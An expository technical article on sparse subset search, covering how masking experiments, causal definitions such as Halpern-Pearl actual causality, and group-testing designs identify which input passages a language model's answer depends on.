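# Sparse subset search: finding and certifying the input features responsible for a model's output

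## What it means to say that an input feature caused an output

Sparse subset search is a family of methods for finding the few parts of an input that a machine-learning model's output depends on. An investigator removes some parts of the input, runs the model on the rest, notes whether the output changes, and repeats this with different parts removed until they can identify a small set. The techniques come from group testing (finding a few positive samples by testing pools of them), sparse regression (fitting a formula in which most terms are zero), and algorithms that shrink a set while preserving a property of it. If only a few parts of the input matter, the number of runs can often grow with the logarithm of the number of parts, so doubling the length of the input adds only a few runs.

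People use subset search to check whether a chatbot took an answer from the documents it was given, or to find text that an attacker planted in them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task *context attribution* and separates two versions of it. Corroborative attribution finds the sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds the sources that led the model to produce it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement, even though there may be no source that supports it. Subset search looks for causes, so it tries to explain the output the model produced, whether or not that output is correct.

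The causal claim is about one output on one input. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the philosophers' term *actual causality* for such claims and contrasts them with general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

### Sixty-four passages

Suppose a language model receives 64 numbered passages of text and is asked where the engineer who designed a certain bridge was born, and it answers "Porto". Only passages 12 and 47 matter to that answer.

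Each passage is a *feature*, one unit of the input that the investigator can keep or remove. In other problems the features are tokens, sentences or image patches. A *mask* is a choice of which features to keep, and 64 passages allow 2^64 masks, about 1.8 × 10^19. The *baseline* is what replaces each removed passage, which can be a placeholder, an average value or nothing at all. A *query* is one run of the model on one masked input.

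The *value function* f(S) is the measured output when only the features in the set S remain. It can be pass/fail, where a run passes if the model still answers "Porto". It can also be a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. N is the full set of 64 passages, so f(N) is the value for the original run and f(∅) is the value for the run with no passages.

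A feature is *responsible* if removing it changes the measured output for at least one selection of the other features. The problem is *sparse* if only k of the n features are responsible and k is much smaller than n; here k = 2 and n = 64. There is some evidence that real prompts are sparse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if excluding it changed the probability of the response by a factor of two or more, and found few relevant sentences even in long contexts, in both news summarisation and question answering. But they removed one sentence at a time, so their count leaves out any sentence that has a duplicate.

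A value function is *additive* if each feature makes its own fixed contribution wᵢ, whatever else is present:

f(S) = f(∅) + the sum of wᵢ over the features i in S.

Any departure from additivity is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on which others remain. Whether a model looks additive can depend on the scale of measurement. In one example from *ContextCite*, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. Removing both lowered the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1−p)), by close to the sum of the drops from removing each alone. The corresponding drops in the probability p would not in general be additive.

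Finally, a value function is *monotone* if keeping more features never turns a pass into a fail, or never lowers a numeric output. This condition can fail for a prompt full of evidence if one of the passages is contradictory or distracting.

### Two truth tables

Saying that passages 12 and 47 matter does not explain how they matter. In one case, passage 12 names the engineer and passage 47 gives that engineer's birthplace, so the model needs both.

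| Passage 12 | Passage 47 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | pass |
| kept | removed | fail |
| removed | kept | fail |
| removed | removed | fail |

In the second case each passage states outright that the bridge's designer came from Porto, and either is enough.

| Passage 12 | Passage 47 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | pass |
| kept | removed | pass |
| removed | kept | pass |
| removed | removed | fail |

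Both functions are monotone but not additive. Let a pass count as 1 and a fail as 0. For an additive function, f({12, 47}) − f({12}) − f({47}) + f(∅) would be zero. Here it is +1 when the model needs both passages and −1 when either one alone is enough.

### Responsible, sufficient, necessary

"Passages 12 and 47 caused the answer" can mean that these two passages are the full list of responsible features. It can also mean that they form a *sufficient set*, one that preserves the output when the baseline replaces everything else, or a *necessary set*, one whose removal from the full input changes the output. Either kind of set is *minimal* if dropping any part of it makes it lose that property. The sufficient and necessary sets differ between the two truth tables.

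| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible features | 12 and 47 | 12 and 47 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {12, 47} | {12} and {47} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {12} and {47} | {12, 47} |

The list of responsible features is the same in both columns, so it cannot distinguish a chain of evidence from a pair of duplicates. The other two rows swap because a set is necessary exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. If the function is monotone, every necessary set must therefore share a member with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave a sufficient set intact, which would preserve the output.

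An investigator who wants to shorten a prompt needs a sufficient set, which has to include only one copy of a duplicated fact. Stopping a planted instruction from working requires a necessary set, which has to include every copy of the instruction. A minimal set is not always the smallest one. If passage 12 suffices alone and passages 5 and 9 suffice only together, both sets are minimal.

A *certificate* is stronger than a sufficient set. Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, define it as a set of positions such that every input that agrees with the original on those positions gives the same output. For passages 12 and 47, this means the output must stay the same under all 2^62 masks that keep both passages and keep or remove each of the other 62. It doesn't cover other changes, such as rewriting passage 30. If the function is monotone, one query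 is enough to check every mask, because if {12, 47} passes alone, every selection that contains both passages also passes. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, also describe a looser notion from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution and the output may differ on a small fraction ε of those that agree with the original on the set.

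Without monotonicity, a sufficient set may not be a certificate. Suppose the model needs both passages 12 and 47, and the prompt also contains passage 30, a correction notice that says passage 47 has the wrong birthplace, and passage 31, which withdraws the notice. The full prompt passes, and so does {12, 47} alone, so {12, 47} is sufficient. But it is not a certificate, because {12, 30, 47} fails. The certificate is {12, 31, 47}. All four passages are now responsible. Passage 31 is necessary, since removing it from the full prompt leaves the notice standing, even though the minimal sufficient set {12, 47} does not contain it.

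### The counterfactual test and its repair

The simplest test of causation is counterfactual. A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Chockler and Halpern trace the idea back to Hume in *Responsibility and Blame*. In terms of masks, passage i is a but-for cause of the answer if f(N) passes and f(N without i) fails. Both passages meet this test when the model needs both, but neither does when either one alone is enough, so the answer then seems to have no cause among the passages.

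The but-for test fails in this way whenever there is a backup cause. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0, where no single vote made a difference. In their second example, taken from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, which almost nobody accepts.

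Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001. They describe a situation by variables and *structural equations*, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention overwrites one equation with a constant and leaves the rest alone. Masking fits this scheme directly: there is one variable per passage, kept or removed, the value function is the equation for the output, and a mask is an intervention. In outline, the Halpern-Pearl definition has these conditions:

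1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is a *contingency*, a hypothetical setting of other variables, under which changing the candidate changes the outcome. Under the same contingency, with the candidate left as it was, the outcome still occurs.
3. The candidate is minimal, so that it contains nothing idle.

If either passage is enough, the contingency for passage 12 is the removal of passage 47. Once passage 47 is removed, the answer depends on passage 12, so passage 12 is a cause. By symmetry, so is passage 47. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) worked out the version closest to subset search, for records in a database. A record is an *actual cause* of a query's answer if there is a set Γ of other records such that the query still returns the answer after Γ is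 removed, but no longer does when the record is removed as well. According to *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015), the same definition applies to monotone queries in general.

For a monotone value function, the actual causes are exactly the responsible features. Without monotonicity, every actual cause is still responsible, but a responsible feature may not be an actual cause. For example, passage 30, the correction notice, is responsible because it turns a pass into a fail in one context, but it does not help produce the answer in any context.

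Halpern later tightened the definition to allow only contingencies that freeze other variables at their actual values. All 64 passages were present, so freezing them changes nothing, and the causes are the minimal necessary sets. If the model needs both of two passages, each is a cause, but if either is enough, the pair is the cause and each passage is only part of it. Halpern sees it as an advantage that this modified version distinguishes the two cases, which the earlier ones do not. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. For subset search, stating which definition is used matters more than which one is chosen, because the modified version leads to necessary sets and an earlier one to the full list of responsible features.

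### What masks cannot settle

So far, the case of Suzy and Billy matches that of passages 12 and 47. In a model with three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, bottle shatters), nothing distinguishes the two throwers. To single out Suzy, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, but holding facts fixed in this way doesn't make the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Whether Suzy alone counts as the cause therefore depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better.

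An investigator who can only mask passages and read outputs can work only with the three-variable model. If the language model took "Porto" from passage 12 and never used passage 47, masking will not reveal that. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) likewise points out that when two regions of a long document state the same fact, masking either or both cannot show which one the model used.

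Such duplicates are common. In one benchmark of questions about long PDFs, Yuan and colleagues found that 19.5% of the test questions had a second copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark marked. From these, they took the questions a model had answered correctly and masked first the marked location, then every copy they had found. Across four models, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct after the first mask but became wrong after the second. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of answers that stayed correct fell from 93.8% to 53.1%. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop is large for every model tested. A language model did the original labelling, and two human reviewers checked 60 questions.

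The 53.1% that survived both masks suggest a further backup, the model's own memory. No mask removes what a model learned in training, and if the model can answer "Porto" from an empty prompt, the empty set is already sufficient. This makes it hard to tell where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tried to identify the source by scoring each passage on how much the claim's likelihood fell when that passage was deleted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method reached between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. Deletion measures how much a passage contributes to a claim's likelihood, which can be close to nothing even for the passage the claim came from.

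### Degree of responsibility

Calling every voter in an 11–0 election a cause is defensible but coarse. Chockler and Halpern grade causes by how far each one is from being decisive. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is here the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. (A feature that is not a cause gets 0.) In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5 each vote for the winner is decisive already, and the degree is 1.

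When the model needs both passages, removing either one alone breaks the answer, so k = 0 and each passage has degree 1. When either passage is enough, removing one breaks the answer only if the other has already been removed, so k = 1 and each has degree 1/2. If the input contains m interchangeable copies of a fact, each copy has degree 1/m.

Meliou and colleagues apply the measure to a search of a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton. A user with Tim Burton in mind is surprised to see "Musical" in the result. Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* has degree 1/3. Musicals by David Burton and Humphrey Burton also put the genre in the result, so both directors must be removed from the database before *Sweeney Todd* is decisive, meaning that removing it would also remove "Musical". Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* has degree 1/5 because it becomes decisive only after four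 removals.

The modified definition gives the same degrees with a different formula, which *AUDITA* (2026) uses to audit harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents. The degree is 1 divided by the sum of the cause's size and the number of variables frozen to demonstrate it. If either passage is enough, the cause is the pair and nothing needs freezing, so each passage's degree is again 1/2. The two degrees add up to 2 when the model needs both passages and to 1 when either is enough, so they are not shares of a whole.

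Computing them can be hard. Even deciding whether a variable is an actual cause is NP-complete for models with two-valued variables (a result of Eiter and Lukasiewicz, cited by Chockler and Halpern), so no efficient general method is known. The problem is worse with a black box, because proving that passage 5 is not responsible, with no assumptions about f, would require comparing the output with and without it in all 2^63 contexts.

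### Scores from removing one feature at a time

An *attribution score* avoids that search by giving each feature a single number for its share in the output. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over many contexts. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes as the log-probability of the response given the full context minus its log-probability with one unit removed. It takes one query per feature plus one for the full input, which is 65 for the bridge question and 10,001 for a context of 10,000 sentences. If f is additive, testing one context is enough, because a feature's effect is the same in every context. Leave-one-out also works when the model needs both passages. When either is enough, passages 12 and 47 both score zero on a pass/fail measure, the same as the 62 passages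 that do nothing. Starting from an empty prompt and adding one passage at a time finds the two passages when either is enough, but misses them when the model needs both. Using both methods can still fail. Suppose that passages 5 and 9 repeat the two-step chain of passages 12 and 47. Removing any one passage from the full prompt changes nothing, and neither does adding any one to an empty prompt, so 130 queries find no causes, although four passages each have degree of responsibility 1/2.

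## Setting up the masking tests

Every search that improves on removing one passage at a time uses a list of masks, each paired with the readout it produced. Before running a search, an investigator has to choose how large a feature is, what replaces a removed feature, and how to record the output. Each choice can change which features the search identifies as responsible.

### The size of a feature

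Suppose each of the 64 passages has ten sentences of twenty words. The features can then be 64 passages, 640 sentences or 12,800 words, and removing them one at a time takes 65, 641 or 12,801 queries. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue for using as few runs as possible because of the cost of each one. Fine features need far fewer queries if the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features, n, since log₂ n rises only from 6 to about 13.6. However, a noisy readout limits how fine the features can be for a given number of queries.

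Fine features also create interactions. Removing all of passage 47 takes away the birthplace, but a model can often fill in a single missing word from its neighbours, so no word in the passage may seem to matter on its own. With coarse features, a passage may contain both the evidence and a distracting remark, and the readout then shows only their net effect.

*Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words as features on 20 conversations from two benchmarks. One attribution method, which samples random groups of features, found more of the true sources with words (recall rose by 0.28 on one of the benchmarks). But the number of runs grew with the number of features, which made words impractical at scale, and the other two methods did better with sentences. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) cites a user study in which sentences worked better than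 paragraphs or whole documents for people checking generated text by hand.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use several unit sizes instead of choosing one. They score large units first, then split only the few that score highest and score the pieces. For the bridge question, this would take 125 queries instead of 12,801: 65 to pick out passages 12 and 47, 20 to test their sentences, and 40 to test the words of one sentence in each. The weakness is that duplicate passages score zero in the first step, so the procedure never splits them.

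Some text should never be masked. Monteiro Paes and colleagues exempt punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts. In the bridge example, the question also has to stay unmasked.

### What replaces a removed feature

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the choice of baseline defines what counts as a feature's absence. With text, an investigator can delete a feature or replace it with a mask token or text from elsewhere. Images have no equivalent of deletion, so investigators usually replace features with black patches or average values. Black is a poor choice when the image has dark areas, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing and the search can never find that pixel responsible.

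A larger problem is that a masked input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour flips the diagnosis to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A search would list those patches as responsible, when the black squares changed the output.

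This *missingness bias* is a systematic lean towards one class, so averaging over many masks doesn't remove it. Its size also varies with the share of features removed. In subset search, a mask that removes 32 passages and one that removes 2 may therefore produce different readouts for reasons unrelated to which passages they removed. Comparing masks of equal size reduces this problem.

Sridhar and colleagues list three kinds of remedy: more realistic replacements, retraining the model on masked inputs, and changing its architecture. Someone with only API access to the model can use only the first. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores z to Wz + b. They fit W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the intact inputs, with a separate fit for each share of features removed. The method takes little compute, but it needs the model's scores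 for every class, and the fitting treats any change in the prediction as an error, including changes caused by the mask removing real evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether to use mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends them, arguing that "He is a [MASK] hand" cancels the meaning of "green" without making the input unnatural. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoid them for models that generate text one token after another, because the outputs degenerate. Even a model trained on mask tokens may not treat them as blanks. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) appended extra masks to the input of LLaDA, a language model that writes by filling in masks, and performance fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. Appending dots instead lowered performance by at most 3 and 10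 points, respectively. In a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of replacement can change a test's result. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, removed the rest, and counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. They either deleted the removed tokens or filled the gaps with tokens from other examples. With Llama-3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen tokens beat the random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under infill, so the same tokens looked either clearly important or worse than chance. That was the most extreme case, and on short texts the median gap was only 1.7 points. Across 28 pairs of model and task, switching replacements changed whether 5 met Basu and Chakraborty's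 threshold for positive evidence. They tested seven models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They recommend running the test with both replacements and trusting a result more when the two agree, which takes twice as many queries.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that, for images, the baselines that remove information most effectively are also the quickest to push the input outside the range familiar to the model. It also reports that using another model to fill the gaps more realistically doesn't resolve this.

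Whole passages are easier to mask than words or patches. A prompt with 20 passages is as ordinary as one with 64, so deleting passages leaves a natural input, although it shortens the prompt and shifts the remaining passages. Substituting passages from another question preserves the length, but the new text may itself affect the output. The evidence on such filler is mixed. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six commercial models 50 facts from a knowledge graph with each question and always kept the facts needed for the answer. Replacing the others with material about an unrelated entity changed accuracy by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

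Filler had much larger effects in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). The prompts state a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In other model families, similar filler lowered that share by up to 38.8 percentage points.

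### Turning an answer into a readout

For a pass/fail readout, the model writes an answer and a rule determines whether it still counts as "Porto". Fouilhé and colleagues let the model write up to ten tokens and looked for an accepted name in them. This takes little compute and works with any model, but it can give the wrong result when the form of the answer changes. For example, if a masked run produces "The passages do not give a birthplace, but it was probably Porto", a ten-token limit would cut the answer off before the correct name appears.

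Canedo ran into this problem when comparing a prompt that required a fixed answer format with one that allowed free text. Changing how the scorer treated answers outside the format reversed which prompt scored higher, so Canedo reported the comparison as unmeasurable.

A pass/fail test also misses any effect too small to change the model's answer. If removing passage 47 lowers the probability of "Porto" from 0.99 to 0.60, the run still passes.

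The log-probability readout avoids generating text. The investigator feeds the model the masked prompt followed by the original answer, and records how likely each token of that answer was. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average over the ℓ tokens of the answer y:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × the sum over t of log p(yₜ | the earlier tokens of y, and the masked input x).

This readout registers small changes, but it measures the likelihood of one particular wording, so it can fall even when the model would still say "Porto" in a different sentence. Averaging over tokens can also hide a large change in one important token. If the answer is a 20-token sentence and only the token "Porto" depends on the passages, a drop in that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers its log-probability by 4.5 but the average by only about 0.22. Scoring only the tokens that carry the answer avoids this averaging problem.

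If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the investigator must also decide whether to keep that reasoning or have the model rewrite it for each mask. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the reasoning as part of the input when tracing a response, and notes that the response is often a distilled version of it. If the investigator masks passages but keeps the original reasoning, "Porto" will stay likely because the reasoning already contains it. To learn what the passages contributed, the investigator has to have the model write new reasoning for each mask.

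Many commercial models return only text. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score how similar the new answer is to the original, for example by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. In one of their illustrations, the original answer is that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston. A masked run that gives only "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4 out of 1, although it names the same city. When they ranked the parts of an input by different readouts, the similarity scores mostly agreed with one another, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.95, but their correlations with the log-probability ranking were only 0.43 to 0.58. They suggest using log-probabilities where available, although 64% of participants in their user study preferred explanations built on one of the similarity scores and 31% preferred those built on log-probabilities.

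### The full input against the empty one

Two checks should come before any search. The first is that the full input and the fully masked input give clearly different readouts. If f(N) passes and f(∅) fails, at least one feature must be responsible, because adding the passages back one at a time has to change the output at some step. If both pass and the function is monotone (which spot checks can refute but not prove), every mask passes and there is nothing to find.

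With a numeric readout, the two values also give a scale. Basu and Chakraborty express the effect of keeping a set S as

(f(S) − f(∅)) / (f(N) − f(∅)),

which is 1 when S preserves the whole effect and 0 when it does no better than an empty input. In their example a film review scores 0.78 in full, 0.72 with two words kept and 0.50 when empty, so the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%. When the full and empty values are close, the denominator is small and noise dominates the result.

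The check has to be made for each question separately. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, found an average accuracy across 12 models of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The models clearly used the documents, but they also answered some questions correctly without them.

The prompt's instructions also have to match between the conditions being compared. With no facts supplied, Canedo's models scored 0.299 when they were allowed to use their own knowledge and 0.035 when they were told to use only the provided facts. In an early version, Canedo gave the facts-only instruction only when facts were present, which made the facts look harmful on questions that took three or four steps. With the same instruction in both conditions, the facts helped at three steps and the result at four was inconclusive, and Canedo retracted the finding.

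The check should use the same replacement as the search, because the baseline can affect the result here too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which, in over 60% of cases, putting an irrelevant passage before a question led six models to disregard an answer they had learned in training. A prompt filled with irrelevant passages may therefore fail the check where an empty one passes.

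### Answers from memory

How often a model answers from memory depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 47,299 false statements about the capitals of 218 countries. On average the models gave the true, remembered capital 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. But rewording the question could change a single model's share by up to 95 percentage points (80 according to the abstract). A test of whether the model behind the "Porto" answer relies on memory should therefore use the exact prompt in use, since results from another prompt are a poor guide.

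*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested how a model's prior knowledge affects attribution. The experimenters gave three open models extra training on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each of the 1,987 test questions came with a context in which half the segments were from those documents and half were not. Four attribution methods ranked the segments before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings of the same text was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the experimenters used the scores to label each segment as known or new to the model, about half of the labels were right, which is what guessing would achieve.

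We can learn more from the model's internal states. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to distinguish passages a model had seen in training from passages written later, using 250 passages for each of nine models. Methods based on text likelihood scored 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the model's internal states with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95, though the signal collapsed on another benchmark. This method requires access to the model's internals, and detecting that the model had seen a passage doesn't show that a given answer came from memory.

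Another approach is to change the facts so that the model can't answer from memory, for instance by inventing a bridge and an engineer. However, the model may behave differently on the changed facts. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models did significantly worse on fictitious documents than on factual ones for questions whose answers changed with the facts.

If the empty prompt fails and the full prompt passes, a search can establish that certain passages made a difference, given this wording and baseline, but not that the whole answer came from them. Suppose the model can supply the engineer's birthplace from its training but not the name of the bridge's designer. Passage 12, which names the engineer, is then enough on its own, and the search may find passage 47 irrelevant even though it contains the birthplace. If the empty prompt already passes, a log-probability readout may still show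 that some passages made "Porto" more likely, but they were not needed to produce it.

### Repeated runs

The second check is that repeated runs of the same masked input agree. They may disagree even at a *temperature* of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that a primary cause of disagreement is that results depend on the batch. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero. It cites shifts of a few points in accuracy between repeated runs, while *Stochastic CHAOS* cites double-digit percentages. Both figures are for whole test sets, where changes in opposite directions cancel, so individual answers may vary more.

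The noise also depends on the token's probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly vary between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 vary significantly. Repeating only the full and empty prompts can therefore underestimate the noise, because the intermediate probabilities occur when the prompt is partly masked. The check should also include a few of these partly masked prompts.

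If repeated runs disagree, the investigator can take a majority vote. Suppose each run gives the wrong pass/fail result 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong when three, four or five runs are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. How much this helps depends on the length of the search. Over 40 queries, single runs would produce at least one wrong result with probability 98.5%. Majorities of five bring that down to 29%, and majorities of nine to about 3.5%, at nine times the original cost.

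The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each run is right more than half the time. If the model is wrong half the time on a mask, the majority result will also be wrong half the time, however many runs are added, so it is better to record the result as undecided than to force a pass or a fail. Repetition also doesn't correct errors that every run shares, such as a diagnosis that changes because of the black squares used for masking.

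## Finding responsible features with pooled pass/fail tests

Once the full prompt has passed and the empty one has failed, the remaining task is to find the passages that matter, using as few runs as possible. The US Army had a similar problem when screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. Testing each man's blood separately was wasteful because nearly all the results would be negative, so in 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive one means at least one of them has the disease. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) surveys the field that grew out of this idea.

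For the bridge question, a pool is a group of passages that the investigator removes together from the full prompt. The test is positive if the model stops answering "Porto". Suppose first that the model needs both passages 12 and 47. Removing a pool then breaks the answer exactly when the pool contains at least one of them, which is the same rule as for blood. (If either passage is enough, the rule fails and the investigator has to build the pools differently.)

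Dorfman's scheme tests each pool once in the first round, then tests every member of the positive pools separately in the second. Dividing the passages into ten pools of six and one of four takes 11 queries. Removing either passages 7–12 or passages 43–48 breaks the answer, so the second round tests those 12 passages, bringing the total to 23 queries. In general, g pools of n/g features take at most g + k·n/g queries, because in the worst case each of the k responsible features is in a different pool. This bound is smallest when g = √(nk), where it equals 2√(nk). For two responsible words among 12,800, the bound is 320 queries. Most laboratories that pooled Covid-19 samples used this scheme, partly because PCR tests are slow and the scheme needs only two rounds.

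### The smallest possible number of tests

A counting argument shows how much better any scheme could do. T pass/fail tests have at most 2^T possible sequences of results. If two different sets of responsible features produced the same sequence, nobody could tell them apart, so there must be at least as many sequences as candidate sets:

2^T ≥ (n choose k), or T ≥ log₂ (n choose k).

With 64 passages, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs. Ten pass/fail tests can produce 1,024 different sequences of results and 11 can produce 2,048, so a search that always finds the right pair needs at least 11 tests. If the investigator knows only that *at most* two passages matter, there are 2,081 candidates, counting the 64 single passages and the empty set, and the minimum rises to 12. With only ten tests, no method can find a randomly chosen pair more than 1,024/2,016 (about 51%) of the time.

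For small k, the bound grows roughly as k·log₂(n/k), so going from 64 passages to 12,800 words raises the minimum number of tests needed to find a pair from only 11 to 27.

By the same argument, removing one passage at a time is inefficient. A pass/fail result gives a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. When two of 64 passages matter, removing a single passage breaks the answer only 3% of the time, so the first test gives about 0.2 bits. Removing 19 passages at once breaks the answer about half the time, so that test gives about one bit.

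### Repeated halving

*Binary splitting*, or repeated halving, gets close to this minimum by choosing each pool after seeing the previous result. The investigator starts with a group that must contain a responsible feature and removes half of it. If the answer breaks, the removed half contains a responsible feature. If the answer survives, the other half must contain one, so it doesn't need to be tested. The search on the bridge question goes as follows.

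| Query | Passages removed | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | breaks | at least one passage matters |
| 2 | 1–32 | breaks | one is in 1–32 |
| 3 | 1–16 | breaks | one is in 1–16 |
| 4 | 1–8 | survives | one is in 9–16 |
| 5 | 9–12 | breaks | one is in 9–12 |
| 6 | 9–10 | survives | one is in 11–12 |
| 7 | 11 | survives | passage 12 matters |
| 8 | 13–64 | breaks | another is in 13–64 |
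| 9 | 13–38 | survives | it is in 39–64 |
| 10 | 39–51 | breaks | one is in 39–51 |
| 11 | 39–44 | survives | one is in 45–51 |
| 12 | 45–47 | breaks | one is in 45–47 |
| 13 | 45 | survives | one is in 46–47 |
| 14 | 46 | survives | passage 47 matters |
| 15 | 48–64 | survives | no others matter |

Query 8 keeps passage 12 in the prompt, since removing it would break the answer whatever else was in the pool. It also keeps passages 1–11, which earlier queries have cleared. The search takes 15 queries, while removing passages one at a time would take 64. An investigator who knew in advance that exactly two passages mattered could skip queries 1, 8 and 15 and finish in 12, one more than the minimum.

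The advantage shrinks as more features matter. With 64 passages, finding each responsible one takes at most seven queries, and the search needs one more at the end, so the worst case for k responsible passages is 7k + 1 queries. With nine, that is 64, as many as testing every passage individually. A better method can raise this limit, but Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof by Riccio and Colbourn that once k reaches 0.369n, or 24 of 64 passages, no adaptive search that must always be right can beat individual testing in the worst case.

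Some queries are wasted because the first few pools are too large. If ten of the 64 passages matter, removing half the passages will almost certainly break the answer, so we learn little from the query. Frank Hwang's refinement starts with pools of about n/k features, which contain one responsible feature on average, and halves only the positive ones. This reduces the main term in the number of queries from k·log₂ n to k·log₂(n/k). With 16 responsible features among 1,024, that term falls from 160 to 96.

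### Choosing all the pools in advance

In halving, each pool depends on the previous result, so the queries must run in sequence. A non-adaptive design fixes every pool beforehand, so all the queries can run at the same time. The investigator then uses the complete list of results to work out which features are responsible, a step called *decoding*.

Aldridge and colleagues illustrate two decoding rules with a small example, which we can restate for seven passages and five pools.

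| Test | Passages removed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 6 | survives |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | breaks |
| 3 | 1, 5 | survives |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | breaks |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | breaks |

The first rule, COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit), excludes every passage that was in a pool whose removal left the answer intact, and treats the rest as responsible. Tests 1 and 3 exclude passages 1, 3, 5 and 6, so COMP returns {2, 4, 7}. The second rule, DD (definite defectives), starts from the same three candidates but returns only those that are the sole candidate in some positive pool. Passage 2 is the only candidate in test 4, and passage 4 is the only one in test 5, so both must be responsible. Passage 7 appears only in test 2, alongside 2 and 4, so the tests don't prove it responsible and DD leaves it out.

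If the pooling rule holds and there is no noise, COMP never misses a responsible feature and DD never includes an irrelevant one. The true set therefore contains every feature DD returns and no feature that COMP rules out, so if the two methods return the same set, that set is the true one. Here they disagree only about passage 7, and a sixth query that removes just that passage would show whether it is responsible.

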